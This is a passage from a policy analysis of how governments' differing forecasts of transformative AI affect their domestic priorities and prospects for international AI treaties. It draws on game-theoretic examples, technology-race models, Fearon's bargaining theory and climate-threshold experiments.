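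*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through climate policy cases in which waiting is best, because knowledge improves quickly and the climate changes slowly, and others in which early action is best, because knowledge improves slowly and a tipping point may be near. AI policy includes both kinds of case. Waiting is easier to defend in labour policy, because employment statistics can reveal a gradual loss of jobs in time for a government to respond. It is harder to defend in computer security, where a new model can change what attackers can do within weeks and defences take much longer to adapt.

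### Which policies move up and down the list

In March 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected powerful AI within the current American presidential term, but had advocated only measures that would help on any timeline, such as independent testing, economic monitoring and investment in chips and electricity. In Clark (2025), *What if the timelines are correct?*, he wrote that these would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI came in 2026 or 2027. He then listed stronger measures that a government would regret if the short timeline proved wrong.

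| Policy area | As the timeline shortens | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules for the most capable models | Rises | Rules take years to draft and staff |
| Chip export controls | Rises, then falls | A very near arrival would depend on chips already delivered |
| Computing capacity | Rises for governments in a race; otherwise changes little | Data centres take years to build |
| Adoption and skills | Falls | Small trials keep their value |
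| Labour policy | Stays about level, but its content changes | Retraining may be too slow |
| Security | Basic defences stay high; extreme laboratory security rises | Strict secrecy slows research |

Clark listed compulsory testing before release among the measures a government might regret. It slows development, and he feared a backlash like the one against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill debated in 2024. These drawbacks bring little benefit in return if powerful AI is decades away, but if it is two years away, testing could catch a dangerous ability before the public has access to it, provided the government already has testers. Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart, so Britain could probably move from voluntary to compulsory tests faster.

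Hospitals and ministries need protection from hackers on any timeline, but the case for laboratory security strict enough to stop a foreign intelligence service depends on how soon the danger is expected, because such security makes daily work unpleasant and slows research. Clark expected companies to abandon it if they endured it for years and the danger never came.

Even a slow timeline can make safety rules and security urgent. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios that policymakers can use to test their plans. In one scenario, progress slows to a plateau, AI settles into narrower uses and talk of an arms race fades. In one ending, the slower pace gives most people time to adapt. In the other, a late advance makes agents more reliable, and researchers strip the safeguards from an openly published model. Criminals use it for automated hacking,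 and the United States, the EU and China hastily ban the open publication of models trained with more than a set amount of computing. The scenarios are fictional and nobody has assigned them probabilities, but they show why a ministry that expects slow progress might still want emergency powers.

The value of export controls depends on when AI research is fully automated and which country would be ahead at that point. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares automation in 2027, 2035 and 2045. It puts an American company in front in 2027, gives China a substantial chance of leading by 2035, particularly if China can make its own advanced chips, and rates the two countries about equal by 2045. Controls on chip sales would therefore matter most if automation came before China had its own supply. Over twenty years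 the advantage would probably run out, and the controls would have given China a further reason to build its chip industry. If automation were only months away, new controls would achieve little because China would use the chips it already had.

Lead time is also a drawback of public computing projects. A data centre that opens in 2030 cannot help a government that expects 2028 to be the decisive year, though it will be useful to one with a longer timeline. Karger and colleagues asked economists about a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would spend 0.4 percent of American output each year on research and infrastructure. The economists expected it to raise growth more than any of the other five policies in the survey. A government worried mainly about losing control of AI could see the same forecast as a reason to hesitate.

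Skills and adoption programmes become a lower priority when a government expects rapid AI progress. A new school curriculum or a reform of hospital purchasing pays off over a decade or more, which suits a government that expects incremental progress. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* recommends plans that pay off before AI changes the world dramatically, since later ones are likely to face disruption. Small trials are an exception. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, wait, or pay a limited amount for a trial. Both waiting and running a trial keep the firm's options open, but only the trial teaches it about using AI in its own work. A government department choosing software faces a similar decision.

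Labour policy remains a priority when governments expect rapid progress, but its content changes. In the rapid scenario, economists expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and they attributed about half the fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI. Several doubted that retraining could keep up with change on that scale. Even so, 71.8 percent of the economists supported retraining and only 13.7 percent supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1 percent of the public who supported the guarantee. The survey questions about policy support did not specify a scenario, so it is unclear whether the same economists would favour broader help if they became convinced that rapid progress was coming.

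### Why a short timeline can argue for racing or for caution

A government's priorities depend on whether it expects people to be able to control transformative AI, as well as on when it expects the technology to arrive. In another invented case, a programme to speed up national AI development costs 1. If transformative AI arrives within five years, the programme gains 10 if people keep control of the technology and loses 10 if they do not. Two factions inside Government A both accept its estimate of a 50 percent chance that the technology arrives in that time, but one puts the chance of keeping control at 90 percent and the other at 30 percent. The programme's expected value is plus 3 for the first faction and minus 3 for the second.

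In Government B, with its 5 percent estimate, the confident faction values the programme at minus 0.6 and the worried one at minus 1.2, so neither wants it and they have little reason to argue. If new evidence persuaded B to adopt A's timeline, the confident faction would want the programme and the worried one would still oppose it, because a shorter timeline makes the question of control more important without answering it.

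The confident faction is close to what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, and the worried faction is close to what they call the extinction doctrine. Not all supporters of dominance want a permanent race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has proposed that the United States first become the clear winner and then offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share AI's peaceful benefits, in return for limits on the spread of the technology. People who fear loss of control would say that the danger comes before any such deal. Supporters of racing would answer that stopping gives no protection if a rival builds the system anyway.

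A cautious government can promise to keep risk below a ceiling, or to resume or finish development by a set date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines these options when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. A firm ceiling may then mean a long delay, while a firm date may mean accepting more danger than the government intended.

### Experiments on timelines and policy preferences

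The arithmetic describes how a consistent planner would reason, but the most direct experiment found that people did not reason this way. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected transformative AI to replace workers in many professions, by 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth, the control group, read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase people's concern about job losses or their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The three forecast groups as a whole worried more about technological unemployment than the control group did, but their policy preferences were the same.

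Only the 2060 forecast by itself significantly raised worry about losing a job. The researchers suggested that people may have found it more believable than a warning of imminent upheaval, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The forecasts barely changed respondents' estimates of when jobs would be lost, so the experiment cannot show how someone who came to expect transformative AI within two years would rank policies. It also covered only labour policy.

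Messages about whether AI will do good or harm had more effect. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those shown no message, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. An invented political statement predicting fewer jobs and worse conditions raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced one saying the future was uncertain raised it by 4.0, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These shifts in support for intervention in general were modest. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education policies.

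Experts may be no easier to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked people with machine-learning training for their views before and after a short reading about AI risk, and found no significant change. Their views on when to build AGI did correlate with their technical beliefs, which differed sharply between those who wanted it as fast as possible and those who never wanted it. This correlation is consistent with beliefs shaping preferences, but people may also adopt technical beliefs that suit a preference they already have.

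### The objection that politics sets priorities

A sceptic could accept the arithmetic but argue that governments don't use it. Parties have ideologies, companies lobby, and voters care about other things, so a forecast may only serve to justify a decision made on other grounds. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, Democrats supported regulating AI more strongly and more consistently than Republicans did. This is some evidence for the objection, although the two parties' officials may have expected different effects from AI. Local officials also have little to do with export controls or frontier models, and the surveys predate most of the evidence governments now rely on.

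Governments do not always follow voters' preferences on AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents an experiment from December 2025 in seven countries, including the United States, China, India, Germany and Britain, on preferences for AI rules in workplaces, policing and warfare. The strength of those preferences varied by country and by field, and existing policy often did not match them. Battiston and colleagues suggest one reason why politicians leave such demand unmet. The political statements in their study changed people's opinions but made them less willing to sign a petition, so a party may gain little from campaigning on AI.

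The public also expects AI to advance more slowly than the people who advise governments do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, respondents estimated when AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate prediction, said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. A minister persuaded by the experts would have to spend money on a danger that most voters think is years further off. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also expected delay. They gave each of six policies at most a 15 percent chance of becoming American law by the end of 2026, and some respondents reasoned that politicians would not act until AI had caused more disruption.

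Forecasts still matter when there are political obstacles of this kind, but the probability has to be higher before a government will act, because a minister has to count the political cost along with the financial one. In the first example, a political cost of 2 would raise the break-even point from 10 to 30 percent. Government A would still go ahead, but an official who thought the chance was 20 percent would not. None of these studies observed a national government before and after its timeline changed, which would be the real test. Even if a forecast and a policy matched closely, it would be unclear which had influenced the other, as it was with von der Leyen's forecast in her budget speech.

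## How different expectations prevent agreement

A treaty needs the consent of every government it depends on, and each of them will judge it by a different forecast. Suppose a treaty would have Governments A and B both hold back the riskiest AI development, and it works only if both join. Joining means a loss of 1 for each government, but if transformative AI arrives within five years, the treaty spares each of them a loss of 10. Government A puts the chance of that at 50 percent, so it expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Government B puts it at 5 percent, so it expects a net loss, 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5. B therefore refuses to join, and the treaty fails even though A expects to gain from it.

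B may have no hostility towards A and no wish to race. Its estimate is below the 10 percent at which the treaty's benefits equal its cost, and it would sign if it came to believe A. A could instead pay B to join, without persuading it of anything. The treaty is worth 4 to A, so any payment between 0.5 and 4 leaves both governments better off by their own forecasts. If A pays 1, for instance, A expects to gain 3 and B expects to gain 0.5. Different expectations therefore need not block a deal, and anyone who blames them for the deadlock has to explain why governments don't make such payments.

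### Obstacles to payment

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked a similar question about why states go to war when fighting is costly and some settlement should leave both sides better off. He doubted that many disputed issues are truly indivisible, because states can pay each other or trade concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Fearon thought that when leaders can't make such deals, domestic politics is usually the reason. Nationalism, for example, made it much harder for them to trade territory.

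A payment for restraint in AI would face the same problem. A's leaders would have to ask their voters to pay a foreign rival for not building something the rival says is decades away. A could pay in kind instead, but B would probably want chips or access to the best models, and those would help B build the technology if it later broke the treaty.

B also has a reason to hide what it expects. Suppose B could be a doubter, at 5 percent, or a believer, at 20 percent. A believer would gain 1 from joining without any payment, but it does better by posing as a doubter and getting paid. If A offers a little over 0.5, B signs in either case and A keeps about 3.5. If A offers nothing, only a believer signs, so A gets either 4 or nothing. Once A is more than 87.5 percent sure that B is a believer, A does better on average by offering nothing. If B is in fact a doubter, the treaty then fails, although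 a small payment would have saved it.

A has reason to understate its fears, because B could demand nearly 4 from a government that admits to a 50 percent forecast. If A claims 14 percent instead, its apparent gain is 0.4, less than the 0.5 that B says it needs, so no payment could satisfy both on their stated forecasts. When both governments misstate their forecasts to get better terms, they can fail to agree on a treaty that would benefit both.

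When governments suspect that each other's forecasts are strategic, neither side learns much from what the other says. If the country with the leading laboratories warns of danger, it may seem to want a freeze while it is ahead. If a country that is behind gives the same warning, it may seem to want time to catch up, and if it dismisses the danger, it may seem to be hiding a secret programme. Beijing's initial suspicion of Anthropic's Mythos model fits this pattern. A government can make its forecast more believable by doing something that would be foolish if the forecast were false, such as slowing its own laboratories, but that would set it back and a rival may exploit it.

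Payments get harder still when a treaty needs more members. Coalition models, which economists have used mostly for environmental treaties, test whether any member would do better by leaving and whether any outsider would do better by joining. For example, a treaty might need five governments to join, with estimates of 50, 40, 30, 8 and 5 percent. The three believers expect to gain 4, 3 and 2, and the two doubters expect to lose 0.2 and 0.5. The believers could easily cover the doubters' combined loss of 0.7, but each would rather the others paid. Each doubter can also demand far more than its loss, because it knows the treaty would fail without it. If the treaty would work without the doubters, the believers can go ahead. The average forecast across all governments therefore matters less than the forecasts of those whose participation is essential. For limits on the most capable models,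 these are above all the United States and China.

### Private information and mutual optimism

In Fearon's best-known example, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of victory, each expects $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. This is mutual optimism, in which the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that wars usually begin when nations disagree about their relative strength.

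Fearon then asked how rational leaders could disagree in this way. He adopted the game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that two rational people with the same information should assign the same probability to an event. On that view, leaders disagree because each knows something the other doesn't, and they could resolve the disagreement by sharing it. They don't share it because each gains by exaggerating their country's strength to win concessions, or by concealing it to hide vulnerabilities.

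Some disagreement about AI fits this account. The American government's tests of unreleased models are classified, and Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld the methods behind their cryptographic discoveries. But Fearon also listed two other sources of disagreement, which he set aside because they fall outside strict rationality. Leaders may be emotionally committed to a belief, and analysts may reason differently from the same facts because the world is complicated. Fearon thought the second entirely plausible, and it probably explains more of the disagreement about AI than secrecy does. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed had much the same public evidence but gave very different odds of rapid progress. If Fisher and Severini are right that the split rests on beliefs no current test can check, governments could share all their secret information and still disagree.

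Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem. Two states may agree about everything and still reject a bargain because one of them will later have a reason to break it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to superintelligence. It gives more weight to the commitment problem and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds superintelligence. The problem also affects the payment from A to B. If A pays in advance, B can take the money and build anyway. If A promises to pay later, B has to trust a government that may by then be far more powerful and no longer need B's cooperation.

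### A short timeline and a large prize

So far A has feared transformative AI without wanting to be first to build it. Suppose A now also expects a prize of 9 from racing. Under the treaty, A would avoid the loss of 10 but give up the prize, leaving it only 1 better off if the technology arrives. Its expected gain from joining falls to 0.5 × (10 − 9) − 1 = −0.5, the same as B's. A now refuses too, although it still thinks transformative AI is 50 percent likely within five years. Even if A were certain the technology would arrive, the benefit of 1 would only offset the 1 it gives up by joining. There would therefore be no treaty even if B fully adopted A's forecast.

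A's expected value of 9 from racing could come from a prize worth 12 that A thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning. If B shares A's timeline and is equally confident of winning, B also expects 9 and also refuses the treaty. Their estimates add up to 150 percent, so they cannot both be right. If both accepted that their chances were even, each would expect 6 from racing. The treaty would then be worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) − 1 = 1 to each of them, and both would sign. This is Fearon's mutual optimism applied to a race instead of a war. The two governments agree on when the technology will arrive but fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who will win.

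The size of the prize also depends on what AGI would let the winner do. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI would let any state disarm a nuclear rival. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off any network, and the attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions. A winner that could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival would gain much less than the dominance doctrine predicts. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, which would endanger the winner too. A government that accepted his argument might value the prize at 4 instead of 9 and keep the loss at 10, which would make the treaty worth 2 to it.

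Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the more a country could gain from superintelligence, the more dangerous it is to race for it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong motive to attack before anyone gets it, and a rushed project is more likely to lose control of its system. They also think a race would undermine liberal democracy in the country that ran it. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that racing is not even in the interest of the likely winner. Both papers show that a government that raises its estimate of the potential gain must, to be consistent, also raise its estimate of the danger of war. They are less likely to persuade a government that trusts its engineers to keep control and expects its rival to race regardless.

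### Models of technology races

Whether a rival will race anyway is the main subject of formal race models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of development. The country that reaches AGI first benefits more. Accelerating alone improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country accelerates, both suffer equal harm, which represents misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. The temptation to accelerate alone is the increase in a country's chance of being first, multiplied by the difference in benefit between first and second place. If first place is worth 20, second place is worth 10 and accelerating alone raises the chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, the temptation is 0.3 × 10 = 3.

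If the shared cost is below 3, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does and both end up worse off than if neither had. If the cost is above 3, they face a coordination game, in which each country wants to accelerate only if it expects the other to. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong describes AI competition in similar terms on Policy Prompt's *The Middle Powers' Stag Hunt*. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own, and both outcomes are stable. He thinks governments are stuck in the second outcome, pursuing smaller gains alone.

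Abraham and colleagues then modeled countries choosing over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI, with ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. They concluded that countries cooperate more easily when AGI is unlikely in any one round. For example, if the temptation is 3, the shared cost is 1, and steady development earns 1 more per round than acceleration until AGI arrives, their formula makes holding back stable only when the chance of AGI in each round is below one in three. The effect reverses if the shared cost is 5 and acceleration earns 1 more per round. Holding back is then stable only when the chance is above one in three, because otherwise the ordinary returns from accelerating outweigh a danger that is probably far off. A shorter timeline can therefore help or harm cooperation, depending on whether governments see AGI itself as more of a prize or more of a danger.

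*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each of two states either races, which brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe, which lowers its chance of winning. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part, each state pauses if its rival does when the harm of a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. A state would pause while its rival raced only if the harm were more than about 8.9 times the benefit. Between these figures, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

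When luck plays a larger part, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives a less certain advantage. Roussel and colleagues describe this factor as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that being confident it is possible encourages racing. If so, Government B's doubts would make a pause easier to reach, whereas in the treaty example they are the obstacle. But one of the two states always wins in the model's equations, so the factor covers luck in the contest but not the chance that neither succeeds. The model therefore can't represent a government that expects no superintelligence for decades. Roussel and colleagues also give both states the same estimate of the harm, and leave differing beliefs to future work.

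*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. Raising the risk of a catastrophe that harms every player equally deters nobody, because the harm cancels out when each decides whether to move first. In the moratorium model, one state's caution can make everyone safer because the winner's caution determines the risk. In *Strategic Preemption*, a state that expects its rival to run the same risk anyway gains no safety by waiting. The paper suggests making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, or sharing the prize, since either would weaken the motive to go first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

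Two governments that fully agreed about the danger of AI could still fail to stop developing it if neither could see whether the other had stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that would all prefer to stop if, and only if, their rivals did. When they cannot reliably observe whether the others have stopped, they fall into a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that someone else will quit first. Governments would have the same difficulty observing secret laboratories.

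*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) is the closest formal treatment of unequal knowledge. In its model, two states with some research capability each decide how much speed to give up for safety. The winner deploys the technology, and the less safety it has chosen, the more likely a disaster that harms both. The paper compares cases where states know neither capability, only their own, or both. The race is at least as dangerous when each state knows only its own capability as when neither capability is known. Full openness leads states to compete less if the gap between them is wide, but to cut corners on safety if they are close. Openness is safer overall unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

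This weakens the obvious remedy for Fearon's problem, which is to share more information. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a state expecting rapid progress probably also believes that a small lead will be decisive. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was achievable. The United States spent heavily to build one quickly, and went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Governments that come to share a short AI timeline might likewise become more willing to take risks.

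False beliefs about a rival can also do harm. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Moscow had hoped the United States would give up, but it built missiles quickly instead. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* makes hostility part of the explanation. When rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

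Emery-Xu and colleagues model states that differ in what they know about capabilities but agree on the value of winning and the damage a disaster would do. Abraham and colleagues assume both countries have identical perceptions. None of these models includes a pair like Governments A and B, who disagree about whether the technology will arrive within the period that matters. The models show how a race can follow from shared beliefs, which weakens the idea that a common timeline would bring agreement, but they don't show how much harder differing timelines make it.

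### Experiments with a known and an unknown threshold

Laboratory experiments on climate cooperation come closer to showing how people behave when they face a shared danger of uncertain size. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of four versions. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip the group bought, but lost €15 if the group bought too few. In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips, an average of 15 each. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

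With the threshold fixed at 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, one player gave far less than pledged and the whole group lost. When Barrett and Dannenberg made the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When they instead made the threshold uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups bought only about 77 chips on average, although their members had proposed an average target of 166. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, including those where the size of the loss was also uncertain, 16 were sure to lose. The other four had at least an 80 percent chance of losing, and all of them lost.

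The payoffs explain why. When the threshold is known and everyone else gives 15 chips, a player who holds back loses €15 to save a few euros. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more expensive chip costs €1 and reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets a €0.05 return. The same chip is worth €2 to the group of ten, so everyone would be better off if all of them bought the chips, but each player does better by leaving it to the others.

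By the same calculation, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five ranges centred on 150, again with ten groups of ten for each.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | The other groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
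|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | Lost | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | At least a 30% chance of avoiding it | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | Lost | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | Lost | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, almost exactly where the theory predicted. The figures for the fixed threshold and the widest range match those in the 2012 paper, so the second study probably reused those groups, leaving only the three middle rows as independent evidence.

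AI also has an unknown threshold, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. If governments behave like the students, they might agree that losing control would be terrible, promise to stay well short of it, and then build more than they had promised. Scientists would have to narrow the uncertainty a great deal before behaviour changed, as the rows from 140–160 downwards show. The groups' indifference to the size of the loss also suggests that governments could disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be without much harm to cooperation, as long as they all thought it worth avoiding.

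The experiments provide less evidence about differing expectations. Every player saw the same range and odds, and a computerised spinning wheel chose the outcome in front of them. The players therefore shared the same uncertainty, whereas Governments A and B hold definite but conflicting views. The players also had equal means and stakes, and played for real only once, for a few euros. Governments negotiate repeatedly and can reward or punish each other, which should help them cooperate. But they are unequal, they cannot be sure what the others have done, and they have no source of odds that they all accept. The result most relevant to a treaty between A and B is probably that a single player's broken pledge cost the whole group its money.

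Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the payoffs so that governments don't have to rely on fear of the threshold. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. In the treaty example, a penalty of more than 0.5 for staying out would bring B in without changing its forecast or paying it anything. Large powers can impose such a penalty on small ones, but imposing one on the United States or China would be much harder.

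### A shared sense of the stakes

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that deterrence and treaties both need rivals to share a sense of the stakes. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew what a nuclear exchange would do, so each understood the other's threats and had its own reason to accept limits. If Government A threatens Government B over an advanced AI laboratory, and B regards such laboratories as ordinary software companies, B may take the threat for economic bullying. B also may not know which of its projects would provoke A. A cannot persuade B to join a treaty by pointing to a danger that B does not believe in. Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude from their model that the United States and China will cooperate only if they reach a "common shared assessment" that the risk of catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being first,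 and if each can verify what the other does.

The content of a shared assessment matters as much as the fact that governments share it. In an essay quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh grants that the leader in AI could plausibly make its advantage permanent at some point, as the dominance doctrine holds. Two governments that both believed this would agree about the stakes, but they would be in the same position as two that each expect a prize of 9. To reach a treaty, they would have to agree that they face a loss that winning would not prevent.

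Kreps thinks governments might reach a shared view if AGI development were faster and more open, which would shorten the uncertain period she fears most. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, answers that the speed of the competition is the danger, because it leads companies and states to neglect safety. Models by Emery-Xu and colleagues support Brundage's view when rivals are close and expect a small lead to be decisive, and support Kreps's view when one rival is clearly ahead.

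The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that governments can sign the same treaty for different reasons. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty this way. Most states without nuclear weapons accepted inspection and restraint in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology, and knew they could not win an arms race. Even Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build a bomb, were unwilling to risk such a race. These states did not need to share the superpowers' view of nuclear war, because the treaty offered them something they wanted, as A's payment does for B. Similarly, B can be deterred from provoking A without believing that transformative AI is near, as long as it believes that A is convinced of this and will act accordingly. Governments could also allow for their disagreement with limits that take effect only if a stated event occurs. B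 could expect to give up little by signing, because it doubts that the event will happen.

This reply is stronger for countries that are behind than for those that lead. The non-proliferation treaty imposed few limits on states that already had nuclear weapons, whereas limits on the most capable AI would fall mainly on the United States and China. A government that joined for a payment may also leave when someone offers it more, or inspect its own laboratories carelessly because it sees little to fear in them. A shared sense of danger does not guarantee compliance either. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case in which rivals recognised a common risk and accepted restraint, but the Soviet Union joined that treaty and secretly went on developing biological weapons.

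## Whether expectations or interests cause the deadlock

In the treaty example, Governments A and B fail to agree if B doubts the danger, or if both accept the danger but each hopes to win the race. The two failures look the same from outside, and people who study AI diplomacy disagree about which one is happening.

Writing in Foreign Policy in May 2026, Nagar notes that most countries have called for some form of international engagement on AI but have taken almost no substantial joint action. Nagar attributes much of this inaction to what people believe about AI. One problem is that people use the term for different things, including chatbots, superintelligence and commonplace algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor have compared this confusion to having only the word "vehicle" for every form of transport. Nagar considers disagreement about the speed and scale of change more important, and illustrates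 it with Acemoglu, an economist, and Amodei, a company head. Since neither of them negotiates treaties, the argument also requires that governments hold similarly different beliefs and act on them.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, attributes the deadlock mainly to interests. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to accept outside limits on them. China cannot accept inspectors who would see its companies' model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Middle powers want investment and access to other countries' models, and fear losing both under strict rules. Companies resist expensive rules and can vastly outspend the people who would enforce them. Industry estimates put the big cloud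 companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion, while the EU allocated €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act.

Wilkinson and colleagues also list disagreement about AI as an obstacle. They write that governments differ radically over how important AI will be, and therefore over how much money and effort it deserves, and that international agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of risk. The two accounts differ on what would help. If differing beliefs cause the deadlock, it should ease as evidence accumulates. Wilkinson and colleagues, however, expect better summits and clearer principles to achieve little, and think rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis that makes inaction too damaging.

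On a stronger version of the interests explanation, governments choose forecasts that suit what they already want. Von der Leyen's prediction of human-like reasoning within a year helped her argue for a flexible budget. In 2023 France and Germany, both home to ambitious AI start-ups, successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the most general models. They cited competitiveness, and had much the same evidence about AI as the other member states. On this view, a country that leads in AI will call the dangers manageable, and one that is behind will ask for rules that also bind the leader.

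The two explanations are hard to separate because what a government wants depends partly on what it expects. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the United States and China are competing for AGI that would give the winner an advantage no rival could match. Only officials who expect such AI have that reason to race. Yet they also describe AI as a peripheral concern to decision-makers. If that is closer to the truth, the rivalry is mostly ordinary industrial competition. Evidence that convinced both sides that even the winner would lose control of AGI could end a race to build it, but would do much less to settle a dispute over market share.

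### What should happen when alarm rises

A shock that alarms every government at once would help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a shock raises Government A's estimate from 50 to 80 percent and Government B's from 5 to 30 percent. If neither government wants to win a race, the treaty is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to A and 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to B, and both sign without payment. If each instead expects a race prize of 9, the treaty is worth −0.2 to A and −0.7 to B, and both still refuse.

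| What to look for | If differing expectations block agreement | If conflicting interests block agreement |
|---|---|---|
| New agreements | Include costly measures, such as inspections or limits on training | Include only measures that leave each side's position alone, such as hotlines |
| Chips | Governments trade them for restraint | Governments keep fighting over them |
| Official views of the danger | Move closer together | Follow each country's place in the race |
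| Rules at home | Tighten even without a treaty | Stay light where companies lead the world |

A shock might also persuade both governments that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, say a loss of 20 instead of 10. The treaty would then be worth 7.8 to A and 2.3 to B despite the prize, and they would sign it. An agreement that required sacrifices would therefore fit either explanation, since the shock would have changed what the governments wanted by changing what they believed. If alarm rose everywhere and governments still agreed to no sacrifices, that would be clearer evidence against the expectations explanation.

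### Uneven alarm in September 2026

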